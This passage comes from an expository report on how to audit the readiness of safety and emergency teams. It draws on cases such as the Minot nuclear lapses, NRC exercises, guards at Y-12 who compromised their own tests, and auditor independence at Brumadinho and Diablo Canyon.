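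A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the defence secretary, investigated the underlying causes. Its chairman was Larry Welch, a retired general who had headed both the Air Force and Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992. The panel's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) described a bomber force preoccupied with its other mission, conventional warfare. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent between 5 and 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. The course for new crews included no nuclear training flights and only one simulator session, and its instructors were not qualified for nuclear missions. A new crew could spend 120 days in Guam in a conventional role before qualifying for the nuclear one.

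Leaders' attention had also shifted. In 1990 the nuclear mission was the main daily work of a four-star general. By 2007 US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, had taken on seven other missions, including space and network warfare. The most senior officer there who worked on nuclear matters every day was a lieutenant colonel filling a colonel's post. In the Air Force's component of the command, 13 of 31 positions were empty.

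Ground crews' standards slipped gradually. Handlers were supposed to finish checking every weapon in the store, which took about 45 minutes, before anyone did anything else, but crews had begun hooking up the trailer during the check. They had once marked racks of unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but at Minot they now used a sheet of paper. An experienced B-52 commander told Welch's panel that "the nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results."

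The nuclear units had nevertheless been passing their inspections. A second inquiry, led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, published *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008). It lists nine nuclear safety and security inspections in 2006 and nine in 2007, and the units passed them all. In 2008 both bomber wings failed. The inspectors may have become stricter after the scandal, and with so few inspections a year the pass rate could vary widely by chance; in 2003 it was 50 per cent. But the panel also found several reasons to distrust the earlier passes.

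The inspections the units had passed tested whether they followed the rules for keeping weapons safe and secure. A separate inspection covered their readiness for the mission, but it was due only once every five years, so people could complete a posting without going through one. It sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. Even a "no-notice" inspection came with 72 hours' warning, whereas Strategic Air Command had given less than an hour. The inspectors' average experience of nuclear work had fallen from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 in 2007. Welch told the Senate that the inspections had become too limited to "really demonstrate operational readiness", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

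Staffing records were no more reliable, because when a unit sent someone to a war overseas, its reports still showed the post as filled. One wing commander told Schlesinger's panel that he was 300 maintenance staff short, and a shortage of maintenance staff left one bomber wing 20 per cent short of its required training flights. Many units obtained waivers from nuclear exercises because they were busy with conventional operations. Promotion boards could see who had served overseas, and standing alert in a missile silo did not count. Between 2000 and 2007, promotion rates were 1 to 14 per cent lower for bomber navigators with nuclear experience than for those without it.

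Welch's panel judged that the land-based missile wings and the Navy's missile submarines, which had only a nuclear mission, had kept their focus. Even so, the Air Force had mistakenly shipped missile components to Taiwan in 2006, and Schlesinger's panel found missile wings short of experienced maintenance officers. Officers who started in missiles moved on to space operations and took their knowledge with them. Having a single mission helped crews stay focused day to day but did not guarantee a supply of experienced people. A competing mission did not make mistakes inevitable either, since the crew that found the warheads worked at a bomber base with the same two missions as Minot.

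The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticised the Schlesinger inquiry's instructions, under which the panel had to both examine the failures and strengthen belief in the nuclear deterrent. The second task is a good reason to discount the panel's arguments for the importance of nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to doubt the training and inspection records.

Expert panels had described the same decline in 1995, 1998 and 2006, with little lasting effect. Change came faster after the two embarrassments. The Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff resigned in June 2008, and in October the service announced a new Global Strike Command to control all its nuclear bombers and missiles, according to The Black Vault's *Bent Spear*. Schlesinger's colleagues called the Air Force "immensely responsive" to their 33 recommendations, Air & Space Forces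 Magazine reported. Their second report found inattention to the nuclear mission across the Defense Department, though they still considered the Navy's stewardship credible, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009).

Three and a half years after the incident, the Defense Science Board found progress but also some serious remaining problems. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that it recommended fewer inspections. Preparing for inspections takes time and can itself become a competing mission. The new command did not solve every problem, and some of its missile crews later cheated on their proficiency tests.

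### The US Coast Guard's ship inspectors, 2007

The US Coast Guard inspects merchant ships and investigates accidents at sea. It also rescues people and intercepts drugs, and its role in maritime security has been much larger since the attacks of September 2001. In 2007 shipping representatives told Congress that security work was crowding out safety work, and the chairman of a House committee proposed moving the inspectors to a civilian agency. Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, wanted what he called "an independent look", according to a transcript published by the service. He gave the job to James Card, a retired vice admiral who had spent 36 years in the Coast Guard and risen to second in command. Card had once run its merchant-ship inspection division, so he knew the work well but was assessing a programme he had helped to lead.

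Card based his report on more than 170 interviews with people in the industry and the Coast Guard, according to Professional Mariner (2008). Their greatest concern was that the Coast Guard no longer considered marine safety important. Many staff did not expect safety work to help them get promoted, and they often left it within a year. The service had only 46 posts for civilian inspectors, who could stay in one port for a whole career. Card recommended doubling the number of civilians.

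The interviews were anonymous, which encouraged frankness, but they yielded mostly opinions. The shipping industry also had mixed motives. Its second main complaint was harsh treatment during inspections and investigations, and while shipowners have good reason to dislike incompetent inspectors, they may dislike strict ones just as much.

Government audits supported the complaint about expertise. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) found that the Coast Guard had a substantial backlog of accident investigations and had conducted some at an inappropriate level. It also found that the Coast Guard had lowered its qualifications for investigators in August 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Coast Guard’s Need for Experienced Marine Safety Personnel* (2019).

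The same history gives reason to doubt that the security mission was the main cause. GAO had reported in 1979 that inspectors needed about three years to qualify and that the Coast Guard moved its staff every two or three years. After the cargo ship *Marine Electric* sank in 1983, killing 31 people, investigators found that its inspectors had lacked the experience to examine such a vessel. The security mission probably worsened an existing lack of experience, but ending it would not have changed how often the Coast Guard moved its officers.

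The Coast Guard responded by adding staff. Its *Marine Safety Performance Plan* (2008) promised 340 more full-time staff by the end of 2009, and by 2019 the service had 138 civilian inspectors, three times as many as Card had counted. Inspectors' proficiency improved more slowly. In an internal study in 2012, 41 per cent of inspectors were not confident about discussing inspection issues with the industry. Three years later the *El Faro*, a 40-year-old cargo ship, sank in a hurricane with the loss of 33 lives, and investigators found that its safety inspections had been inadequate. The admiral then in charge of the programme told Congress that another 1,000 inspectors would not solve the problem without better training, information and procedures. The Congressional Research Service could not determine what a decade of effort had achieved.

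### FEMA, 2025–2026

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates American disaster relief, lost staff while taking on unrelated work. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that more than 4,300 employees left in fiscal year 2025, about 17 per cent of an average workforce of about 25,134. Departures were up 55 per cent on the year before, according to ASIS International's *FEMA Workforce Reductions Affected Emergency Response Capacity, GAO Finds*.

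GAO's main criticism was that FEMA had cut its workforce without assessing whether it would still have enough staff for its mission, including its legal duties. Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says* quotes the auditors as writing that FEMA was "not positioned to determine" whether it had the right people in the right posts. The inspectors at British Energy reached a similar conclusion in 1999.

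Figures from an earlier review, GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025), suggest that FEMA's reserve of staff was shrinking. Newhouse (2025) reported in *FEMA Staffing Shortages Could Hinder Disaster Recovery Efforts, GAO Says* that only half of the agency's senior executive posts were filled by mid-June 2025. FEMA expected about 600 volunteers from other federal agencies for that year's hurricane season, compared with almost 1,300 in the response to two hurricanes in 2024 (Douglas, 2025). But the agency was overstretched even before the cuts. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, GAO found that at one point FEMA had just nine trained employees nationwide to help survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires apply for aid.

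The evidence that FEMA also diverted staff comes mainly from a July 2026 report by House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats. It describes FEMA employees working on the government's immigration enforcement campaign and quotes a witness who said Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) "could not have done this work without FEMA". As the opposition party, the Democrats had an interest in an unflattering account, but FEMA confirmed the roles to GAO in writing. Chris Currie, who directs GAO's work on emergency management, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he knew of no earlier case of FEMA staff going to other agencies to hire people for them. He added that ICE's parent department had clearly needed more help.

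The harm to disaster response depends on which staff were reassigned. FEMA had a hiring freeze from January 2025 to May 2026, so its recruiters may have had little to do, and lending them to another agency may have done very little harm. Losing experienced disaster managers would be far more serious. An auditor would need to know the qualifications and hours of the people reassigned, and how quickly FEMA could recall them. GAO has since made recommendations to the agency and asked Congress to consider action, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

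### When a second mission is harmless

Some people have argued for giving the same team more than one mission. After the Second World War, supporters of leaving ship inspection with the Coast Guard argued that it fitted well with search and rescue, and Allen told Congress in 2007 that safety and security reinforced each other. Schlesinger's panel also warned that long uneventful periods can reduce a nuclear unit's vigilance, so a team with no other duties might not be the readiest.

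However, a second job maintains only the skills it requires. Conventional missions gave B-52 crews plenty of flying but gave weapons handlers no practice in accounting for warheads. The Navy fits this argument less easily, because the ships in Japan spent more time deployed than those at home, and sailors use seamanship whenever they are at sea. But routine voyages offer little practice in the rare situations that lead to collisions, and a crew working 108 hours a week has little energy left to learn.

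Welch's panel did not object to nuclear bombers fighting conventional wars, which they had done for decades. But in the past only part of the force had done so for long periods, and now the whole B-52 force concentrated on conventional work more or less permanently. The panel proposed giving the nuclear commitment to each squadron in turn, so that some crews always had it as their main job. The Air Force planned four-month turns, each after two months of preparation. Schlesinger's panel wanted twelve-month turns and proposed counting the staff as "deployed in place", so that nobody could send them elsewhere. Under rotation, a squadron's nuclear skills will fade between turns, so an auditor would have to check the next squadron as well as the one on duty.

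A second mission is likely to be harmless if it uses most of the skills needed in an emergency and the team has protected time to practise the rest. Team members must also be able to drop the other work as soon as they are needed for the safety task, which is difficult if the same event makes both jobs urgent. An auditor can check skills and practice time from training records and rosters, but someone has to call people in without warning to find out whether they would get back in time.

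## Exercises, and who designs and scores them

In an exercise, a team responds to a simulated emergency while others watch. Reviewers want to see exercises because training records can be false. When the Department of Energy reviewed the guard force at its Oak Ridge nuclear sites in Tennessee, it found that some guards had signed attendance sheets for refresher training they never received.

Accurate records can also leave out weaknesses that exercises expose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests guards at nuclear power plants with mock commando raids, called "force-on-force" exercises. In a 2026 background paper, NRC staff reported that, even after years of inspections and earlier raids, the exercises still exposed weaknesses that were hard to see in a plant's security plans. For example, some guards needed to change how they moved and identified targets to avoid shooting one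 another.

Someone has to design the emergency scenario, run the exercise and score the response. If the team being audited or its employer does any of these jobs, it can influence the result.

### A nuclear plant's emergency exercise, step by step

Every two years, each American nuclear plant practises its response to a serious accident in front of inspectors. The plant writes the scenario itself. NRC's *Attachment 71114.08*, an older version of the inspectors' instructions, gives the deadline for submitting the scenario as 60 days before the exercise. Under the current version, NRC's *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026), the plant must also supply its objectives, a timeline of events, the main messages players will receive and the expected participants.

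The objectives centre on four tasks. Staff must declare the emergency's severity on a fixed scale, notify state and local authorities, estimate the radiation doses people could receive, and recommend ways to protect the public, such as evacuation.

About 45 days before the exercise, inspectors review the scenario with the plant's planners and FEMA, which assesses the outside authorities. They check that it differs enough from the plant's recent drills and makes physical sense. For example, if the reactor core has melted in the scenario, simulated radiation levels in the plant should rise, and a leak should not stop until someone has dealt with its cause. The NRC budgets only 10 to 12 hours for this review and leaves the technical data to the plant. It keeps the scenario out of its public files until the exercise is over.

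During the exercise, controllers give the players simulated readings and messages. They must not coach the players, and NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) directs inspectors to look for prompting, because a hint can hide a weakness.

Several of the tasks have time limits. If the plant declares an emergency at 10:00, it must tell the outside authorities the emergency's level by 10:15. Inspectors hold the plant responsible if a call fails because its telephone list is out of date. If the emergency plan commits the plant to having a technical support centre within an hour, the centre's staff must have arrived and be ready to take over its duties from the control-room shift by 11:00.

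The plant's staff then use criteria from a guide by NEI, the industry's trade association, to judge whether each of their declarations, notifications and recommendations was accurate and on time. The inspectors do not disclose any weaknesses they saw until the staff have finished their critique and senior managers have reviewed it. If the staff overlooked or misjudged one of those weaknesses, the inspectors can treat the critique itself as deficient. This sequence tests whether the staff can find their own faults, which is valuable because the inspectors will not evaluate another full exercise for two years.

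The plant has to correct the weaknesses, and inspectors look for them again at the next exercise. Inspectors can also seek a "remedial exercise" if players knew too much in advance, if the scenario didn't let them demonstrate key skills, or if they performed too poorly to show they still had those skills.

### What a pass shows

Passing an exercise shows that one group of people coped with one scenario on one day. Staff know the date in advance, so the exercise reveals little about who would answer a call at night. At La Porte, both backup coordinators would have been at work for a weekday exercise.

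A plant can also improve its result by rehearsing and by putting forward its best crew. The NRC may order a retest if the same people recently practised largely the same scenario, but the plant can still prepare them for that general type of accident. The NRC warns inspectors that one success "by one well-drilled team" does not necessarily prove that a plant has solved a problem. An auditor can reduce the risk of a misleading result by choosing the crew from the duty roster.

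People may also behave differently in front of visitors. The NRC tells inspectors, in its procedure for smaller drills, to exclude any drill that a plant stages for an outside organisation, because it may not show how staff would act in a real event. The same objection applies to the NRC's own biennial exercise. It helps that inspectors based at the plant watch a drill in the years between, but staff presumably know they are being watched then too.

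The small number of exercises is harder to remedy. A team that would fail one exercise in four has a 42 per cent chance of passing three in a row, and still has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. Ten exercises would take 20 years at this rate, and few of the original members would still be there. An auditor usually learns more from a failure than from a pass because a failure identifies something specific to fix, unless the simulation itself caused the failure.

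### The guards who had seen the attack

The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge makes nuclear weapons parts and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked the Energy Department's inspector general to help investigate.

The day before a performance test, two members of the guard force due to take part watched simulations of all four attacks, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do, but the inspector general considered the results "tainted" because the two would have been able to recognize from certain early events which attack was under way.

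Investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said guards had received secret details of tests since the mid-1980s, such as which building and wall the attackers would choose. Others described guards following the attackers on their preparatory tour, or parking trucks where defenders could use them as cover. Managers allegedly replaced weaker guards with better ones and kept six or seven extra guards armed and on stand-by. Some guards reportedly put the batteries in their laser sensors backwards, or smeared the sensors with mud or Vaseline, to stop them registering a "fatal" shot.

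The evidence for these older claims is weaker. The inspector general found the witnesses credible but had no documents to support or refute their accounts. Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied passing on test details and said colleagues might have misread ordinary training in the site's most vulnerable areas. Wackenhut had worked at Oak Ridge only since January 2000, so the earliest claims concern its predecessors. All of these contractors had the same incentive, however. Under its contract, Wackenhut helped plan the tests its own guards took, and its fee depended partly on its performance.

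The problem returned in 2012, when the Energy Department sent inspectors to examine the guard force after intruders broke into the site in July. On the night of 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the department had emailed the questions and answers to the site's main contractor to check their accuracy. The contractor forwarded them to a manager at the guard company, where officers passed them down the ranks as a study aid. One officer wrote that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions and answers in hand during an audit.

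The guard company's staff said they had not meant to cheat, which the inspector general found hard to believe. The department had involved the contractor because its own officials at many sites did not know enough about guard work to check the questions. The inspectors rewrote the test before anyone took it. Oak Ridge Today reported that the company, by then called WSI Oak Ridge but also known as Wackenhut, later lost its contract at Y-12.

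### Wackenhut as attacker and defender

Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's commercial nuclear power plants. In June 2004, five months after the inspector general's report on Y-12, NEI hired the company to supply the mock attackers who tested those plants.

Before 2001, the mock attackers were police officers or guards from other plants, sometimes even from the plant being tested, and their tactics were often poor. The NRC wanted better attackers and considered forming its own team, but decided to set standards and let the industry recruit one. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found that the Energy Department had offered to supply attackers, a workable alternative that NRC staff left off the list of options they gave the commissioners. The department would probably have used Wackenhut Services, the subsidiary that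 guarded Y-12, so this option would not have kept Wackenhut out entirely, but the subsidiary had no nuclear power plants to protect.

The watchdog group POGO called NEI's choice a "blatant conflict of interest". NRC (2004) replied that the attackers would have no part in evaluating the exercises. NRC inspectors chose the targets, approved the attackers' plans and judged the outcome. NEI also promised that the head of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the team would include guards from competitors' sites, and that nobody would attack their home plant.

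This reply addresses concerns about biased scoring better than concerns about the attackers' effort. An attacker can hesitate or choose a poor route without changing the target or the score sheet. The NRC had contractors follow the attackers to watch for this, but its officials accepted that the contractors could not see everything. One NRC director had also wondered whether Wackenhut might attack plants guarded by its competitors harder than those it guarded itself.

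The NRC's inspector general considered the safeguards reasonable but could not be sure they kept the two sides of the company apart. NEI's promises were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them. NEI could check the team's membership but had to rely on the chief executive's word about who reported to whom. The exercise schedule was also less secure than it should have been, and an employee on loan to NEI may have told a plant the date of its test. Investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had leaked a scenario, though this does not rule out collusion elsewhere. The case against Wackenhut in its role as attacker rested on opportunity and motive, whereas investigators at Y-12 had established that a leak took place.

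### Malmstrom, 2014

A test can also become unreliable when its results affect the careers of the people who take it. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test. By the end of the month it had suspended 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, some because they knew about the cheating and did not report it. Investigators had discovered the cheating during a drug inquiry, not through the testing system.

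The pass mark was 90 per cent. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, said the officers had cheated to get perfect scores, not to pass, because commanders used the results to help decide promotions. The Air Force had spent several years trying to reverse the wider decline in its nuclear units, and this pressure made the scores less useful for that purpose, because a commander cannot tell who needs more training if almost everyone scores 100. Nobody could rely on the marks as evidence of competence, though the cheating does not prove that the crews were incompetent, since many could probably have passed honestly. The service later made the monthly tests pass-or-fail.

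### The NRC gives plants a larger role

Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to hold force-on-force exercises at least every three years and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. NRC staff list three safeguards: mock attackers independent of the plant, standard laser equipment that the NRC supplies, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little input from the plant. The attackers still come from teams that the industry manages.

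In April 2026 the commissioners decided to relax this system. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), plants can immediately take a larger part in writing scenarios. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop running exercises and will instead watch one that the plant runs. The commission's staff had proposed in NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the NRC run two exercises per visit, because a single one might end quickly or involve only a few guards. Plants could have written the scenarios, subject to NRC approval. The staff acknowledged that even this could raise doubts about independence.

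The NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and an ineffective result will no longer count as a violation in itself. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that this would encourage both sides to learn instead of trying to win. He also expected more realistic scenarios because plants know their own buildings best. Edward Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of nuclear security, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling, with the NRC as a passive spectator, according to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*. The NRC replied that dropping pass-or-fail results would greatly reduce concern about conflicts of interest.

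The Malmstrom case partly supports the NRC's argument, because people have less reason to cheat when less depends on their score. But a plant that performs badly may still face expensive repairs, so some incentive to cheat will remain. The NRC also does not apply its three safeguards when it observes a plant's own exercises, which is a bigger problem. Its staff must present a transition plan by June 2028, and unless that plan provides substitutes for the safeguards, a plant will be able to influence the attackers, the equipment and the scenario at the same time.

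### Rules for a test that people can trust

These cases suggest that the people who write, run and score an exercise should not work for the team's employer or have pay that depends on the result. They also need enough expertise to check the test themselves. The Energy Department gave the 2012 test to the contractor because its own staff could not check it. An auditor who lacks specialist knowledge should bring in experts from another site or former practitioners with no remaining ties to the team.

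The tester also has to protect the scenario. Few people need to know it, and each should sign an agreement listing the material to keep secret. The email at Y-12 in 2012 did not include these instructions, and the contractor's official said he thought the secrecy rules covered only practical exercises. Preparing several scenarios and choosing one on the day limits the damage from a leak. Recording a forecast of the result also helps, since the manager at Y-12 became suspicious in 2003 only because the guards had done so much better than the computer predicted.

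Auditors should use both short-notice and announced exercises, and report them separately. Short-notice exercises show what a team can do in an ordinary week, while announced ones let it practise something too complex to improvise. Brian (2004), in *Speech by POGO's Executive Director Danielle Brian*, urged the NRC to give plants only two weeks' warning, leave guards unsure when in a shift the mock attack would come, and hold most tests in the dark.

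Finally, the tester should publish failures. Otherwise an organisation can repeat a test until its team passes and announce only the last result. The strongest objection is that a list of poorly defended plants could help an attacker. The NRC gave this reason in 2004 for withholding its detailed security findings. The objection is less persuasive for an emergency crew that was slow to answer a call, or for a weakness that the plant has since corrected. Even where the details must stay secret, a regulator can publish how many tests it ran, how many teams failed and how many repairs are overdue.

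### The cost and danger of surprise

Live tests require a lot of money and staff. Each one at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000 in 2003, so the site relied on computer simulations and used live exercises only to check some of them. A mock raid on a nuclear power plant requires controllers at every post and a second set of guards, because the first must keep protecting the plant. An emergency exercise may also take state and local officials away from other work.

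Surprise exercises are more dangerous because armed guards who do not know about a test could shoot the mock attackers, and real intruders could take advantage of the confusion. In the mid-2000s the NRC gave plants ten weeks' notice of a mock raid for safety and logistical reasons. Even the critics at POGO wanted some warning, though a shorter one.

These are good reasons to announce the date of a large exercise, but the tester can still withhold the target, the hour and which crew will take part. After learning that extra guards had been waiting on stand-by, Wackenhut's managers at Oak Ridge introduced a "snapshot", recording where the guards were at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. This made it harder to add guards for the exercise, and it didn't require sending unexpected attackers onto the site.

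Checking whether people can get back to their posts costs much less. An auditor can call a team in at a random hour, note who answers and how soon they could start work, and then let them go. The call does not test their skill, but it would have revealed the gap in La Porte's weekend cover without putting anyone in danger.

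## What independence means and which ties break it

A reviewer is independent to the extent that no tie to the audited team's employer, or control by it, could affect what the reviewer examines, finds or publishes. An employer that does not write or score its team's test can still influence the verdict by choosing the reviewer, paying for the audit, deciding which records to hand over, or asking for changes to the draft report.

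### Independence of mind and independence that others can check

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), the rulebook for auditors of American government programmes, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that a "reasonable and informed third party" would see no reason to doubt the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism. The international code of ethics for accountants makes the same division. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, explains that "independence of mind is not enough" because an impartial observer must also see the auditor as independent.

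The appearance of independence matters because nobody can inspect a reviewer's state of mind, but outsiders can read a contract, a list of donors or a marked-up draft. A reviewer who hides a tie will also appear independent, so appearance is useful only if the reviewer discloses enough for others to check.

A reviewer can have either kind of independence without the other. McDonald's team, which reviewed the space shuttle, included people from NASA and its contractors, yet it criticised NASA's job cuts. A reviewer with no link to an organisation may still have made up his mind before the audit starts. GAO counts strong political or ideological convictions as a threat to objectivity, so a lifelong opponent of nuclear power would struggle to qualify as an independent auditor of a reactor's emergency crew.

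### Seven threats

The table adapts GAO's categories to audits of safety teams.

| Threat | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The reviewer's income depends on the firm | An inspection company earns a third of its revenue from one refinery owner |
| Future work or a job | The reviewer hopes for something the firm can give later | The lead auditor applies for a post at the firm while writing the report |
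| Reviewing one's own advice | Criticising the team would mean criticising the reviewer's earlier work | A consultant designs a shift roster and later audits it |
| Familiarity | Friendship, family or long association makes the reviewer too trusting | An inspector has visited the same control room for 15 years |
| Pressure | Someone threatens or hurries the reviewer | A manager warns that a bad report will end the contract |
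| Dependence for access | The firm can withhold the people, places or data the reviewer needs | A researcher publishes a critical report and cannot get back in |
| Control of scope or publication | The firm decides what the reviewer examines or what readers see | The firm leaves night shifts out of the audit, or deletes a finding |

Payment, future work, earlier advice and familiarity are conflicts of interest, because they give the reviewer a reason to prefer one finding over another. Control of scope can distort an audit even if the reviewer has no preference. For example, an auditor who never sees the night roster cannot report the gaps in it. GAO tells auditors to consider threats to independence together, since several minor ones can add up to a serious one.

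### Brumadinho, 2019

On 25 January 2019 a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale burst at Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. Four months earlier the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had confirmed that the dam was safe, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had reported drainage problems in March 2018, and its staff had noted that the dam fell short of the required stability factors.

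TÜV SÜD was formally an outside reviewer, but it could lose its contract with Vale. BBC's *Brazil dam* reports some evidence that the inspectors worried about the company's contracts if they did not certify the dam. Two other companies had refused to approve it and lost the work. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm for knowingly disguising* reports that prosecutors alleged Vale executives had pressed a TÜV SÜD engineer, Makoto Namba, to declare the dam stable "or risk losing the contract". A prosecutor quoted by Agência Brasil (2020) described a system of "retaliation and reward" for auditing firms, and said TÜV SÜD had taken on a leading role in managing the dam's risks, which would mean it was also reviewing its own work.

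Both companies have contested such accounts. *Brazil’s Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam* reports that Vale argued in court that Namba's accusing finger pointed "to no one but himself". TÜV SÜD denies responsibility for the deaths and said its declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. But in March 2019 it wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams, because the calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". The letter is good evidence that TÜV SÜD's certificates were unreliable, but weaker evidence that Vale was the reason, since engineers can be too optimistic without being threatened.

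The two refusals show that a reviewer can resist pressure. But even if every reviewer were honest, an owner could improve the odds of getting an unsafe dam passed by replacing those who refuse. Suppose each firm has a 20 per cent chance of passing an unsafe dam by mistake. If the owner dismisses each firm that refuses and asks up to three, the chance of a false pass rises to 49 per cent, assuming the firms' mistakes are unrelated. The public would see only the final certificate, so an audit report should name any earlier reviewers who refused to sign or lost the work, and explain why.

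### Diablo Canyon, 1981–1982

The NRC had to define an independent reviewer after a design error at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. The plant's two reactors are mirror images of each other. In September 1981, six days after the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), received a licence for low-power tests, it reported that engineers had used a drawing of Unit 2 to check whether equipment in Unit 1 would withstand an earthquake. More errors emerged within weeks. Palladino, who chaired the NRC, recounts in *Diablo Canyon Licensing Concerns* (1983) that the commission suspended the licence in November and ordered a review by "a qualified and independent company".

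PG&E had already hired a consultancy, Robert L. Cloud Associates, to look for other mistakes. At a meeting on 3 November a senior NRC official, Harold Denton, asked how PG&E would handle comments on Cloud's draft and preserve independence. PG&E's lawyer replied that the company did not have the report and that the NRC was welcome to see it first. But PG&E already had drafts. NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982) found that the lawyer did not know about them, but that six PG&E employees at the meeting did, as did Cloud himself. Two of the six recognised that the lawyer's statement was misleading, but neither corrected it. PG&E commented on three drafts before the NRC received one.

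The investigators took sworn testimony from 25 people and found that some of PG&E's comments would have made the report less critical if Cloud had accepted them. Cloud's staff testified that nobody had pressed them to accept the comments, and both companies had routinely exchanged drafts in this way for years. PG&E's written contract called the consultant "independent" only to make clear that he was not an employee, for purposes such as workers' compensation. Cloud's staff may well have kept their independence of mind, but the NRC could not check this until it obtained the earlier drafts. Its commissioners went on to discuss whether Cloud could remain eligible as an independent auditor.

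Palladino sent the commission's criteria to Senator Alan Simpson on 22 February 1982. The NRC put competence first. It ruled out anyone with "direct previous involvement" in the work under review and listed five other ties to consider:

- earlier work for PG&E on similar seismic design;
- earlier employment by PG&E;
- a significant holding of PG&E shares;
- a member of the household who worked for PG&E;
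- a relative in PG&E's management.

The criteria also required the reviewer either to record every comment on its drafts, any resulting change and the reason for it, or to issue only a final report that PG&E had not seen in advance. The NRC would distribute the report itself. California's governor and the plant's opponents in the licensing case could comment on PG&E's choice of reviewer.

The final version covered only "similar" work, but an earlier draft covered "any" seismic design work a reviewer had done for PG&E. When Skjei (1981) applied that draft in an NRC memo in *Diablo Canyon Unit 1, Seismic Verification*, Cloud failed because it had worked on two projects at the plant since 1979. Teledyne Engineering Services, another proposed reviewer, failed because it had held a $1.2 million contract concerning pipe supports.

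On 23 February two House committee chairmen, John Dingell and Richard Ottinger, wrote to the NRC objecting to an account of the criteria that Palladino had sent them three weeks earlier. They accused him of confusing independence with competence and with freedom from conflicts of interest. They cited evidence that Cloud and PG&E had together tailored the audit's scope to suit the company. Palladino had told Congress in November that a reviewer must be free from editorial comment, and the chairmen accused the commission of abandoning that standard.

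Their distinction is sound, because a reviewer could pass all five checks and still let the client decide what to examine. The criteria did not cover scope, though the NRC's order separately required NRC approval of the review programme. The rule on drafts was a reasonable compromise, since it let PG&E correct mistakes but kept a record. The argument continued, and in November 1983 a member of Congress complained to the NRC that PG&E had been invited to comment on another draft report, about quality assurance.

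Palladino replied to Dingell that the auditor should be competent yet "as independent as possible". That spring the NRC accepted Teledyne as manager of the review, with Cloud's firm as a subcontractor. These were the two firms that had failed the December test. Teledyne's supervision added a check on Cloud's firm, but the two men in charge, William Cooper and Robert Cloud, had both worked at Teledyne from 1969 to 1971. In September the NRC wrote to Cooper that people were still confused about what contact with the reviewers was appropriate.

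### Two current standards

GAO's standards rely more on a procedure than on a list of forbidden ties. Auditors identify threats to their independence, judge how serious they are and apply safeguards, such as removing a colleague with a financial interest from the audit or asking another organisation to repeat part of the work. If no safeguard is adequate, they should decline the audit or stop it. If they discover a threat after publication that would have changed the report, they should tell the report's users, remove the report from their website and post a notice. This edition of the standards applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

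This procedure can catch ties that nobody thought to list, but it makes auditors the first judges of their own independence. Terms such as "undue dependence" on one client's income, or "recently" employed, are not defined with figures. GAO is firmer about management work. An auditor who takes on management's responsibilities has lost independence, and one who writes management's plan for correcting its faults has created a threat to it. This threat could easily arise in a readiness audit, because a short-staffed team may want help with the plan. In a performance audit, the type closest to a readiness audit, GAO lets auditors sell the organisation otherwise prohibited services if these do not relate to the specific subject of the audit.

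The European Union relies more on numerical limits. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor must not have provided services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months and must promise not to provide any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

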